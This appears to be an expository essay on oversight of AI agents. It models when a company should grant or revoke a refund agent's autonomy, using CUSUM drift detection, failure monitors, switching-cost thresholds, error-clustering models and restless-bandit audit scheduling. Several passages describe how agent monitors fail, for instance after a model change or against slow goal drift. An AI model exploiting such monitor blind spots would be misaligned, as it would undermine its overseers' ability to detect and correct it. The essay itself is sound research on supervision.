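Suppose a memory fails in 5% of uses while its facts are current and in 25% after they change. If each failure raises the score by as much as each success lowers it, the score still falls on average after the change, because successes still outnumber failures. Only an unusual run of failures can then trigger an alarm, and making false alarms ten times rarer multiplies the detection delay by about 2.4. The correct rule gives a failure about seven times the weight of a success. At one false alarm per three million uses,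 it detects the change in 54 uses, while equal weights take 13 times as long.

A refund agent needs far more unequal weights, about 2,560 to one. If the ratio were below 999 to one, even a degraded agent's score would fall on average.

Zhou and colleagues tested the rules on questions whose answers depended on a database that they edited during the test. Five open models with up to 8 billion parameters each answered streams of 200,000 questions, and the researchers checked a random tenth of the answers. They compared the rules on the same 156 outdated memories, drawn from all five models. Counters modelled on two existing systems, ExpeL and ACE, left about half of these memories in use at the end, compared with 2% for the correctly weighted rule. The average delay in withdrawing an outdated memory was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the weighted rule, with each delay capped at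 10,000.

Fast retirement was not always better. On real changes to Wikidata, where few answers changed each year, the counters gave three times as many outdated answers as one of the stricter methods but were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall. A slightly outdated memory was often better than fresh reasoning by these small models. The tests also relied on an exact check of each answer. A refund desk has such a check only if someone traces the payment.

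Change notices and a change detector work well together. When the system received notice of only half the edits, retiring memories based on those notices alone left 325 outdated answers per 10,000 questions. Adding the detector reduced this to 28. A refund company could likewise restart its trial after every announced model update and use a CUSUM to catch unannounced changes.

Other monitors look for failure within a single task. E-valuator stops runs that seem likely to fail. It takes the highest suspicion score reached at any step of each earlier successful run, then sets its alarm threshold so that few of those runs would have crossed it. Sadhuka and colleagues tested it with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On one set, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the unadjusted scores caught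 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones.

Such false-alarm rates are far too high for revoking an agent's autonomy, but the alarms could help auditors choose which refunds to check. If the alarms were as accurate at the refund desk, auditors who checked every flagged refund would examine about 310 a day and find 78% of harmful errors. A random sample of the same size would find 31%. Lower false-alarm rates require more data. E-valuator needs about 3,000 successful runs for calibration to keep the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the same number that the zero-failure bound gives.

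*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a cheaper monitor that learns only from healthy runs. It predicts the next step's text, model uncertainty and tool use, and accumulates its prediction errors with a CUSUM. Dubey collected 2,823 runs with four models. The monitor detected 48% to 100% of cases where an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset, but it missed slow drift away from the goal.

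The monitor also stopped working when the model changed. When calibrated on one model and tested on another, it distinguished healthy from failing runs no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model restored its performance. A company therefore can't rely on such a monitor right after the provider replaces the model, which is when the agent is most likely to have changed. In a separate test on failures that Dubey had not planted, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs, even after calibration at the same randomness setting.

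Simple fixed checks did better than the monitor. Dubey's checks recalculated each total from the data the agent had received and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. In 120 later runs, 64 of them healthy, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The two sets total 127 healthy runs without a false alarm. By the zero-failure bound, that supports a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 42, which could still mean 24 false alarms a day at the refund desk.

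A refund agent could use the same kind of check to compare each payment with the order and the returns policy before sending the money. Each payment the check blocks is a near miss that the company can add to its CUSUM without waiting for an audit. The company would still need audits because the check cannot detect a forged claim or a wrong entry in the order database.

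## Granting and revoking together: two thresholds and unequal costs

If changing an agent's autonomy level cost nothing, and the company learned of every harmful error immediately, it could use one threshold for both decisions. It would let the agent act alone whenever its belief in the agent's reliability was above the break-even 74%, and review everything whenever that belief was below. In practice, the company has to find other work for the reviewers when it grants autonomy, and get them back when it revokes it. Because of these costs, it needs one threshold for granting autonomy and another for revoking it.

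### Why switching costs create a band

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. He showed that the firm should wait for a higher price to enter, and a lower price to leave, than a simple calculation suggests. The simple calculation sets the entry price at running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry, and the exit price at running costs minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the two best prices, the firm stays as it is, whether idle or active. Economists call this effect hysteresis, and it was significant even when entering and leaving cost little. Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they wait for prices well above average cost before they invest, and absorb operating losses for long periods before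 they close.

For the refund agent, the belief takes the place of the price. Suppose a grant and a later revocation cost the company S dollars between them, and that it learns of every harmful error immediately at both autonomy levels. If it waits for one more refund before granting autonomy, it gives up the expected gain on that refund. But if that refund turns out to be a harmful error, the belief falls so far that the company would have had to revoke a fresh grant, so waiting has saved it S dollars. It should therefore grant autonomy when

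0.70b − 2.00(1 − b) > S × (b/10,000 + (1 − b)/1,000)

The second bracket on the right is the chance of a harmful error on the next refund. The switching cost effectively raises the cost of each error by S. If S is $1,000, the cost of an error rises from $3,000 to $4,000, so the highest acceptable error rate falls from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 4,000.

To decide whether to revoke a doubtful permission, the company compares what it expects to lose on the next refunds by keeping it with the S dollars that keeping it saves if the belief recovers. The table gives both thresholds for an agent that drifts once in 60,000 tasks. The last column starts from 98%, the highest the belief can reach for such an agent. A first error reduces it to 84%.

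| Cost of a grant and a revocation | Grant above | Revoke below | Clean refunds before a grant, from even odds | A second error leads to revocation if it comes within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 74% | 1,230 | 2,660 refunds |
| $100 | 75% | 63% | 1,310 | 1,660 refunds |
| $500 | 79% | 51% | 1,590 | 910 refunds |
| $1,000 | 83% | 44% | 1,910 | 520 refunds |

Even a $100 cost puts a gap of 12 percentage points between the two thresholds, in line with Dixit's result for small costs. Most of the widening comes from a lower threshold for revocation. At a belief of 44%, a day of autonomy would lose about $800 on average. But if the company revoked autonomy at that point, it might spend $1,000 unnecessarily, because a run of clean refunds may soon restore the belief.

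The band reduces needless switching. If the agent stays good, a company with a single threshold revokes autonomy by mistake about once in 52,000 refunds, while a company with the $1,000 band does so about once in 135,000. However, the band also delays withdrawing autonomy from an agent that has degraded, from about 2,100 refunds to about 2,700. The calculation leaves out repair, and a company that repairs its agent after every revocation should revoke somewhat earlier. AWS's five-point gap between promotion and demotion is a band of this kind, although AWS does not derive its width from the cost of switching.

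The grant threshold depends on the sum of both costs, so a company that plans to dismiss its reviewers needs stronger evidence beforehand, even if dismissing them is free.

### When the agent's state is hidden

Unlike Dixit's firm, which can see the price, the refund company can't see the agent's state. *Trend Following Trading Under a Regime Switching Model* (Dai, Zhang and Zhu, 2010) solves a closer problem, in which an investor has to infer from past prices whether a stock market is rising or falling overall. The best times to buy and sell depend on the probability that the market is rising, with one threshold curve for buying and another for selling. The rising market corresponds to the agent's good state, each price movement to a refund, buying to granting autonomy and selling to revoking it. *A free boundary problem arising from a multi-state regime-switching stock trading model* (2020)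 adds a fee for every trade and a third position, in which the investor bets on a fall. A company with three autonomy levels would likewise need a threshold for each step up and each step down.

The thresholds are curves because the best decision can depend on how much time is left. Suppose a grant and a revocation cost $500 each, and a new model will soon replace the agent. A grant can't repay its cost in the last 710 refunds before the replacement, even if the company is certain that the agent is good, and a revocation can't in the last 250, even if the company is certain that the agent is degraded.

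Unlike an investor, who sees the same prices whether or not they hold the stock, the refund company learns more under review than under autonomy, so it may do best to interrupt autonomy while it is still profitable. Suppose the company learns nothing about unattended refunds, one day of full review reveals the agent's state, repairs are immediate and free, and switching costs nothing. With drift once in 60 days, the best routine is five days of autonomy followed by one day of review, which earns about $490 a day. The company would then interrupt autonomy when its belief had fallen to 92%. If it waited until the belief reached 74%, after 18 days, it would earn only about $315 a day. If each interruption cost $1,000, the best routine would have eight days of autonomy between reviews.

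Economists have found early exits of this sort for other reasons. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, studied research projects with uncertain outcomes and found that a firm may do best to abandon one while it still expects a profit. Switching costs therefore do not always make slow revocation the best policy. It suits a company that sees errors quickly and has high switching costs, but not one that learns about its agent only by reviewing it.

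### One full cycle

A company forgoes $0.70 for each task by which it grants autonomy too late, and loses $2.00 for each task by which it revokes autonomy too late. Revoking late costs nearly three times as much per task, but which mistake the company should worry about more also depends on how long each one lasts.

In this example, a new agent is in fact good, but the company initially puts the probability of that at 50%. Granting or revoking autonomy costs $500 each time, so the company grants it when the probability reaches 83% and revokes it when the probability falls to 44%. The company learns of every error immediately, and a repair takes two days. The table shows averages and excludes false alarms.

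| Stage | Refunds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial under review | 2,600 | forgoes $1,800 |
| Grant | – | costs $500 |
| Autonomy in the good state | 60,000 | gains $42,000 |
| Autonomy in the degraded state | 2,700 | loses $5,400 |
| Revocation | – | costs $500 |
| Repair, with full review | 2,000 | forgoes $1,400 |

Over these 67 days, the company earns $35,600 more than it would have by reviewing everything, or about $530 a day. The late revocation costs three times as much as the late grant, because each day of delay costs about three times as much and the two delays happen to be almost equally long.

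Different delays would change this result. If harmful errors came to light 30 days late, the degraded agent would cost another $60,000 and the whole cycle would lose money. A company that required the nine-day test of 9,000 refunds would forgo $6,300 on a good agent, more than it loses by revoking autonomy late. In this example, granting autonomy late costs more than revoking it late once the grant takes more than about 7,700 refunds.

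Fast revocation also limits the losses from a modest grant threshold. If the company grants autonomy when its belief that an agent is good reaches 83%, one grant in six goes to a degraded agent. Such a grant loses about $3,300 before the company revokes it. A false alarm costs a similar amount, because the company pays for an extra revocation and grant and forgoes the gains from a good agent while it rebuilds its belief.

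The cycle assumes that a revocation takes effect at once, but actions approved earlier may still be waiting to go through. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is approved under its old limits and then waits in a queue while new evidence tightens them. Unless something stops it, the order goes through under the old limits. Shajari's system gives each change of authority a new version number and rejects any action approved under an older one. It blocked these orders in tests on a simulated trading desk. A refund company would need a similar check on payments that the agent has approved but the bank has not yet sent.

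### When the fallback is worse than the agent

So far, review has caught every error, so withdrawing autonomy has cost money but has always been safe. Suppose instead that the reviewers have left, and that after a revocation temporary staff process refunds in the agent's place. They cost $1 per refund and make a harmful error on one refund in 2,000, which brings the cost of this fallback to $2.50 per refund, errors included.

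| | Reviewers who catch every error | Temporary staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fallback per refund | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Each task of late grant | forgoes $0.70 | forgoes $2.20 |
| Each task of late revocation | loses $2.00 | loses $0.50 |
| Break-even belief | 74% | 19% |

The late grant would now cost more than the late revocation, $5,700 against $1,350 with the delays from the full cycle. The company should let the agent work alone from the first day, at even odds, and revoke only when it is fairly sure that the agent has degraded. If the temporary staff made errors on more than one refund in 1,500, even the degraded agent would cost less than they do.

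Doctors may perform colonoscopies better with AI assistance than without it. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points. On that figure, a hospital that examined 1,000 patients without AI while it waited for more evidence would find adenomas in about 81 fewer people than it would have with AI. The AI marks suspicious spots for a doctor and doesn't act alone, so the hospital is withholding a tool rather than autonomy, but waiting to grant an agent autonomy does the same kind of harm.

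People who favour caution as the default can point out that the worst loss from an autonomous agent may be far larger than the average one and may fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Review also produces evidence, so too much caution tends to correct itself, while too much autonomy may not.

The opposing view is based on the fact that the fallback makes errors too. Incident reports leave out the harm that an agent would have prevented, so decisions based on them will lean towards withholding autonomy. Drug regulators face the same problem. An overcautious organisation discovers its mistake only if it runs a trial.

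Much of this disagreement depends on the error rate of an organisation's own fallback, which the organisation can measure. Where staff have a known error rate and the agent's losses are capped, the break-even belief already accounts for both kinds of harm, so there is no reason to add further caution. The case for extra caution is strong where a single error could cause a loss that can't be reversed or limited.

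### Staff who lose skill

The agent's autonomy can also weaken the fallback. Staff who no longer do the work may get worse at it, and some leave. The organization then loses more from revocation the longer autonomy has lasted.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four endoscopy centres in Poland, which at the end of 2021 had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

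The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

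The study was observational, so it can't establish that the AI caused the decline. The patients differed between the two periods, and the doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for other patients, so the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start also showed the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

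Two further details make the result harder to interpret. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI arrived. After adjustment, that gap was too small to rule out chance. If it is real, either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else, such as the heavier workload, reduced detection both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much within a few months. They use this to dismiss other explanations based on the passage of time, but it also counts against rapid deskilling. A sudden fall would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill.

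Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal. Giving AI agents more autonomy may therefore erode people's skills, but nobody yet knows by how much.

If the effect is real, it may also have inflated the measured advantage of AI in the 20 trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may have done worse without AI because they were used to working with it. An organisation that compares its agent with its staff after a year of autonomy could overestimate the agent's advantage for the same reason.

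The detection rate in Poland fell by about a fifth. If the refund company's reviewers declined similarly and missed 21% of harmful errors, reviewing a degraded agent would cost $1.63 per refund instead of $1.00. Revoking would then save only $1.37 per refund, and the break-even belief would fall from 74% to 64%. The company would be right to leave the agent's autonomy in place even if it was less confident in the agent, because review would catch fewer errors.

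Lost capacity has a similar effect. If half the reviewers have left, the company can check only 500 refunds a day after a revocation, and a degraded agent still loses $1,000 a day on the rest. To avoid this, the company could have its staff keep reviewing a random tenth of refunds, which it needs for audits anyway. This may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 47% of examinations without the AI after it arrived, but their unassisted detection rate fell.

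### A model for errors that come in clusters

The two-state model assumes that a degraded agent stays degraded until someone repairs it. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, instead assume that one error makes the next more likely for a while. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misdiagnose the confusing result. They model this with a Hawkes process, in which the current error rate is a baseline plus a contribution from each past error, and each contribution fades with time.

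Yan and colleagues first tested whether knowledge of past errors helps to predict new ones. They fitted models with and without this history and scored each by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to events in data not used for fitting. AgentLogs contains records of coding agents working on GitHub. In 78 sessions with 52 errors, including the history improved the score for the timing of errors by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) and the score for timing and type together by 15.3 (6.1 to 25.2). ODCV-Bench tests agents on tasks with conflicting goals. Its 950 runs include 9,017 decisions, 270 of them failures, and the history improved the score by 4.2 per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

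The gain is real but modest. The timing score improved by about 0.19 per error across the 52 errors in AgentLogs, which means the model with history assigned each error about 21% higher likelihood, on average. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The error labels are provisional, and they enlarged the test set after earlier experiments with the model. The intervals don't account for either problem. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task could produce several.

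The second part of the work simulates a supervisor who chooses between autonomous operation and a mode in which a person directs the work with the AI's help. The supervisor also chooses how carefully to check. Each handover incurs a fee, and the supervisor controls how soon a handover is likely to happen, but not exactly when. Yan and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and scored it on project quality minus costs and risk. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

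| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without the timing of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No handovers | −98.1 | −96.0 |

The policy that used the error history came close to the benchmark. Without the timing of past errors, the learned policy did worse than leaving the person in control throughout. Yan and colleagues tried eight learning methods, and only one beat permanent human control when the person started in control. Flexible handover is therefore not easy to get right, even in a simulator.

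The simulated policy also showed hysteresis. When the handover fee rose, the supervisor switched less often, so whoever started in control kept it longer. The person's share of the time therefore fell when the AI started in control and rose when the person did. The strength of error clustering mattered even more. When the AI started in control, the person had control 0.9% of the time if past errors had half their normal influence, 46.4% if they had normal influence and 73.6% if they had 1.5 times their normal influence.

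Clustered errors can justify a brief revocation. Suppose each harmful error by the refund agent adds 1 in 200 to its error rate, and this extra risk falls by about 1% per refund. After roughly 300 refunds, autonomy is again cheaper than review. Reviewing those 300 refunds saves the company about $1,200 on average, so the revocation is worthwhile if revoking and restoring autonomy costs less than that in total. After drift, the company would have to review thousands of refunds or repair the agent.

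The whole benefit depends on responding to errors quickly. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor observes each error promptly, and they name detection delays as future work. If the refund company learned of an error a day later, the agent would already have processed 1,000 more refunds and the cluster of errors would be over. The model also assumes that checking weakens the link between one error and the next. Its handovers are too slow for emergencies, which Yan and colleagues leave to a separate override.

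### Authority as a matter of degree

Authority need not be all or nothing. In Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, an organisation has an AI's recommendation and a reference recommendation from a method it has already validated. It acts on a weighted mixture:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α runs from 0 to 1, but Dixon's program picks it from a short list of values. The organisation can't observe the true state of its surroundings, so it updates a belief about that state and chooses the weight with the best expected long-run result. This makes the problem a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. A penalty on the weight grows when the belief is uncertain or has just changed sharply, and when a mistake would be serious.

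Dixon compared this policy with five simpler rules in simulated financial markets, with 100 runs for each of four kinds of AI. One rule keeps the weight fixed. Another follows the AI's stated confidence, and a third follows only its past reliability. The fourth, "Bayesian shrinkage", pulls the decision strongly towards the reference method. The fifth imitates SR 11-7, US bank regulators' guidance on model risk. All six had the same information.

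| Quality of the AI | Best rule (score) | Second (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage (−0.0016) | POMDP (−0.0022) |
| Unstable | POMDP (0.0482) | SR 11-7 style (0.0389) |
| Improving | POMDP (0.0557) | SR 11-7 style (0.0077) |
| High | POMDP (0.0472) | SR 11-7 style (−0.0042) |

The simpler rule did better than the POMDP when the AI was always poor. Careful updating gains an organisation nothing in that case, because the right answer is to ignore the AI, and the simpler rule stops relying on it sooner. The POMDP's advantage was largest when the AI was improving or already good.

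The comparison favours the POMDP, however, because the POMDP is designed to maximise that kind of score. Its average rank on the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment return relative to risk, was 3.0 out of six, level with the rule that follows the AI's stated confidence. In a test on historical market data, as Dixon improved the AI's evidence from a degraded version to the original, the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

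Dixon's simulations also put a price on caution. The table shows average annual growth of the portfolio over 500 runs.

| Quality of the AI | Reference method alone | AI alone | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Unstable, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Near perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy gave up 2.8 percentage points of growth a year when the AI was nearly perfect and saved 8.1 points when the AI failed. On these figures alone, the cautious policy is better for an investor who thinks the AI is at least about a third as likely to fail as to be nearly perfect.

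A refund company can choose what share of refunds the agent handles alone. The expected gain from autonomy is proportional to that share, so if only the next task's value matters, the best share is all or none. An intermediate share makes sense when reviewing has another benefit. For example, reviewing a random tenth of a good agent's refunds costs the company $70 a day in lost gains, but it provides evidence of any drift in the agent's reliability and keeps reviewers in practice.

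## Many agents and limited attention: restless bandits

The refund company has had only one agent so far, and in most of the calculations it learned of every harmful error immediately. A larger company may run twenty agents and have enough auditors to check only a few of them each day. If it learns about errors only through audits, its knowledge of the agents it doesn't check goes out of date, and each morning it has to decide which ones to check.

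### From slot machines to audits

Mathematicians call such choices bandit problems, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In a multi-armed bandit, a gambler faces several machines, or arms, and plays one at a time. The gambler can play the arm that has paid best so far or try another to learn whether it pays better. Niño-Mora (2023) reviews the field in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* and credits Gittins and Jones with the breakthrough. They showed that each arm has a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on that arm. A gambler who discounts future winnings does best by always playing the arm with the highest index. The result requires that arms stay the same while nobody plays them.

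AI agents can change while nobody checks them. In 1988 Peter Whittle extended the problem to restless bandits, whose arms change whether or not anyone plays them. His examples included treatments for a mutating virus, aircraft that track submarines, and workers who tire and recover. For the company, an arm is one agent on one kind of task, and playing it means auditing it. An agent that issues refunds and answers emails counts as two arms, because it may get worse at one job but not the other. Niño-Mora's review lists a closely related problem, in which human operators help semi-autonomous robots that get stuck.

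### Which of two agents to audit

Liu and Zhao (2011), in *Dynamic Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Cyber Networks*, solve a problem that fits the company's well. Intruders can compromise any part of a network without anyone noticing. The defenders can check only a few parts at a time, and they fix any that they find compromised. If a good agent degrades with probability q each day, the chance that it has degraded t days after a clean audit is

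p(t) = 1 − (1 − q)^t

This is the drift step of the belief update, with no evidence to offset it.

Suppose the company has two agents that work without review. The refund agent degrades on average once every 60 days, and then costs $2,700 a day more than a good one. An email agent, which answers routine questions, degrades on average once every five days, and then costs $500 a day more. An audit reveals whether an agent has degraded, and if it has, the company repairs it by the next day.

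A simple rule is to audit the agent with the higher expected loss today, which is p(t) times the daily cost c of a degraded agent. One day after both agents had clean audits, the expected loss is $100 for the email agent and $45 for the refund agent, so the email agent should be audited first. If the company audits neither, the refund agent's expected loss passes the email agent's on day 12.

This rule ignores how long a repair lasts, which is 60 days on average for the refund agent but only five for the email agent. Whittle's method takes this into account by putting a price λ on each audit and considering each agent separately. If the company audits an agent t days after each clean audit, and waits one day longer after a repair, its average daily cost is

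(λ + c × (p(1) + … + p(t))) ÷ (t + p(t))

The top line is the price of one audit plus the expected losses since the last one, and the bottom line is the average number of days between audits. The Whittle index is the price at which auditing on day t costs the same as waiting until day t + 1. Solving for λ gives the formula that Liu and Zhao derive:

index = c × [p(t+1) × (t + p(t)) ÷ (1 + p(t+1) − p(t)) − (p(1) + … + p(t))]

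| Days since a clean audit | Expected loss today, refund agent | Expected loss today, email agent | Index, refund agent | Index, email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | $100 | $44 | $86 |
| 3 | $133 | $244 | $260 | $410 |
| 7 | $300 | $395 | $1,160 | $1,190 |
| 8 | $340 | $416 | $1,480 | $1,360 |
| 12 | $493 | $466 | $3,070 | $1,890 |
| 30 | $1,070 | $499 | $15,100 | $2,480 |

The index gives the refund agent priority from day 8 instead of day 12. The index of a long-neglected agent levels off at c/q, because repairing an agent that has certainly degraded saves c dollars a day for 1/q days on average. That limit is $2,500 for the email agent and $162,000 for the refund agent.

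The best audit schedule therefore depends on how scarce audits are.

| Price of an audit | Audit the refund agent after | Audit the email agent after |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 4 days | 3 days |
| $1,000 | 7 days | 6 days |
| $2,000 | 10 days | 14 days |
| $3,000 | 12 days | Never |

The email agent gets slightly more audits when each audit takes few resources, but none when each takes many. In the second case the agent has almost certainly degraded, but an audit isn't worthwhile because a repair would give only five good days.

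A company with a fixed number of auditors can calculate every agent's index each morning and audit the agents with the highest ones, without knowing the price. With ten agents of each kind, three audits a day correspond to a price of about $1,000. With only six audits a week, nearly all should go to the refund agents. The break-even belief still applies, so if the auditors can't return to a refund agent within 18 days, the company should put that agent back under review.

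### When the index is a good guide

The index makes sense only if each arm is indexable, meaning that as the price of an audit rises, the set of situations in which it is best to leave the agent alone only grows. If a company should audit an agent at a price of $500 but not at $300, no single number can measure how urgent the audit is. Liu and Zhao prove that every arm in their intrusion problem is indexable.

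Even then, the index policy is usually an approximation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard, even when the arms change in a completely predictable way. This means they are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. If each of 20 agents was last audited between 1 and 30 days ago, there are about 3 × 10^29 possible combinations of audit times, while the index requires only 20 separate calculations, one for each agent.

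Whittle derived the index by requiring the limit on audits to hold only on average, instead of every day. Weber and Weiss later studied a growing population of identical arms, with the number of audits growing in proportion. They showed that the average reward per arm from following the index approaches the best possible, provided that the mix of states in the population settles to the same equilibrium from any starting point. This condition is hard to check in general, but they proved that it always holds for arms with three states.

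For identical agents, the intrusion problem has a simple, exact solution. The company should always audit the agents most likely to have degraded, which are the ones it has gone longest without auditing. Liu and Zhao prove that this rule is optimal over any period, and the company can follow it without knowing the drift rate or the cost of an error.

All these results assume that arms change independently. Agents built on the same model violate this assumption because one bad update can degrade all of them at once. If an audit finds one agent degraded soon after an update, the company should check the others that use the same model, regardless of their indices.

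### Audits that reveal less, and agents with more than two states

The example assumes that an audit settles whether an agent is good. In *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (2020), Mate, Killian and colleagues named such problems "collapsing bandits" because observing an arm collapses the uncertainty that has built up since it was last observed. Their arms are patients who may stop taking tuberculosis medicine, and a health worker can visit only a few each day. The worker's belief about a patient depends only on the result of the last visit and the time since then. This let Mate and colleagues calculate the index about a thousand times faster than earlier methods, with similar results for patients.

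They also found that the best arm to visit isn't always the one in the worst condition. Depending on how much a visit helps, it may be best to visit an arm when the estimated probability that it is in a good state is low, high, or between two limits. Visiting when that probability is high makes sense if a visit can prevent a lapse but rarely reverses one. A company that can seldom repair a degraded agent might therefore spend its effort on maintaining good ones.

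If auditors counted only harmful errors, an audit could not show for certain whether the refund agent was good or degraded, because a degraded agent often makes no harmful errors in a day. Counting near misses would make the answer nearly certain, because at the rates in the earlier example a degraded agent has about 20 a day and a good one about two.

*Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026) studies checks that can prove an agent good but not bad. Suppose a good agent passes a difficult test 80% of the time and a degraded agent never does. A pass then proves the agent is good, while a failure lowers a 90% belief that it is good to 64%, and a second failure soon afterwards lowers it to 26%. Niño-Mora proves indexability for part of the range of possible thresholds and finds no violation in numerical tests of the rest. In simulations, the index policy usually beat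 the standard alternatives. However, it sometimes fell well short of a theoretical upper limit, and tests with two types of arm gave no sign that it becomes optimal as the number of arms grows.

Real agents may also have more than two levels of reliability, and proofs of indexability then need stronger assumptions. One earlier result required a discount factor below 0.5, so for a company that makes daily choices, a loss tomorrow would have to count less than half as much as the same loss today. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (Meshram, Krishna and Kaza, 2026) replaces that limit with a condition on how far an audit's result can differ from what the company expected, which allows the future to count almost as much as the present. In the paper's simulations, the index did better than both auditing by today's expected reward and auditing in rotation.

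### When the company doesn't know the drift rate

The index depends on q, which the company has to estimate. If it audits the refund agent about once a week, it will discover roughly six changes in a year, which leaves an error of about 40% in the estimate. The schedule isn't very sensitive to this error. When drift is rare, the best interval is roughly the square root of 2λ/(cq), so overestimating q by 40% makes the interval about 15% too short. Underestimating it by 40% makes the interval about 30% too long, which raises the combined cost of audits and undetected drift by about 3%.

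A harder case is one in which the rates themselves keep changing. Researchers then measure a policy by its regret, the expected shortfall compared with someone who always knows the best option at that moment. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They limit the total change in expected rewards over T tasks to a "variation budget" V. An agent whose expected reward falls by 0.1 and later recovers uses up 0.2 of the budget. With K options, they prove that the smallest regret any policy can guarantee is of the order of

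(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Their policy discards everything it has learned after every Δ tasks and starts again. A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from:

1. Learning which option is best costs about √(KΔ) in each period. There are T/Δ periods, so the total is T × √(K/Δ).
2. Relying on outdated results costs up to about V × Δ in total.
3. The two costs are equal when Δ is about K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then of the order given by the formula.

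If nothing changed, regret would grow no faster than the square root of T, so the average shortfall per task would shrink quickly. With a fixed variation budget, it shrinks more slowly. If the budget grows in proportion to T, as it would for agents whose providers keep changing them at a steady rate, the shortfall never disappears. The company can reduce it by slowing the changes, but cutting the rate of change to an eighth only halves the guaranteed shortfall.

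Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that three ways of reducing the influence of old data can all achieve the best possible order of regret: periodic restarts, sliding windows and gradual discounting. The choice between them matters less than matching the length of memory to the speed of change.

*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) combines a sliding window with the Whittle index. Its policy estimates how each arm changes using only recent data, widens the margin of error to allow for drift within the window, and then uses the most favourable estimate within that margin. Regret grows with T and V as in the formula above. If the variation budget is unknown, a second bandit algorithm chooses among several candidate values, which adds some regret.

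This doesn't yet solve the audit problem, because Shisher and colleagues assume that the decision maker sees how every arm changes, including those left alone, whereas the company sees an agent's state only when it audits. They also measure regret against the relaxed version of the problem, because nobody can compute the true optimum for many arms.

### Retesting demoted agents

Unlike the rejected treatment in the one-armed bandit, a demoted agent can improve while nobody uses it. Its provider may repair it, and a company that never tests it again won't find out.

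Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that any policy with regret as low as log T over T tasks in a stable world must have regret of at least the order of T/log T when the world can change. When nothing changes, the best policies try an inferior option only about log T times. Some of the gaps between trials are then at least of the order of T/log T tasks long, and if the option becomes the best one during such a gap, the policy misses it. For a year of 365,000 refunds, leaving out constants, T/log T is about a month's work. Policies designed for change can keep regret close to the square root of T if the number of changes is limited, but they have to keep testing options that look worse.

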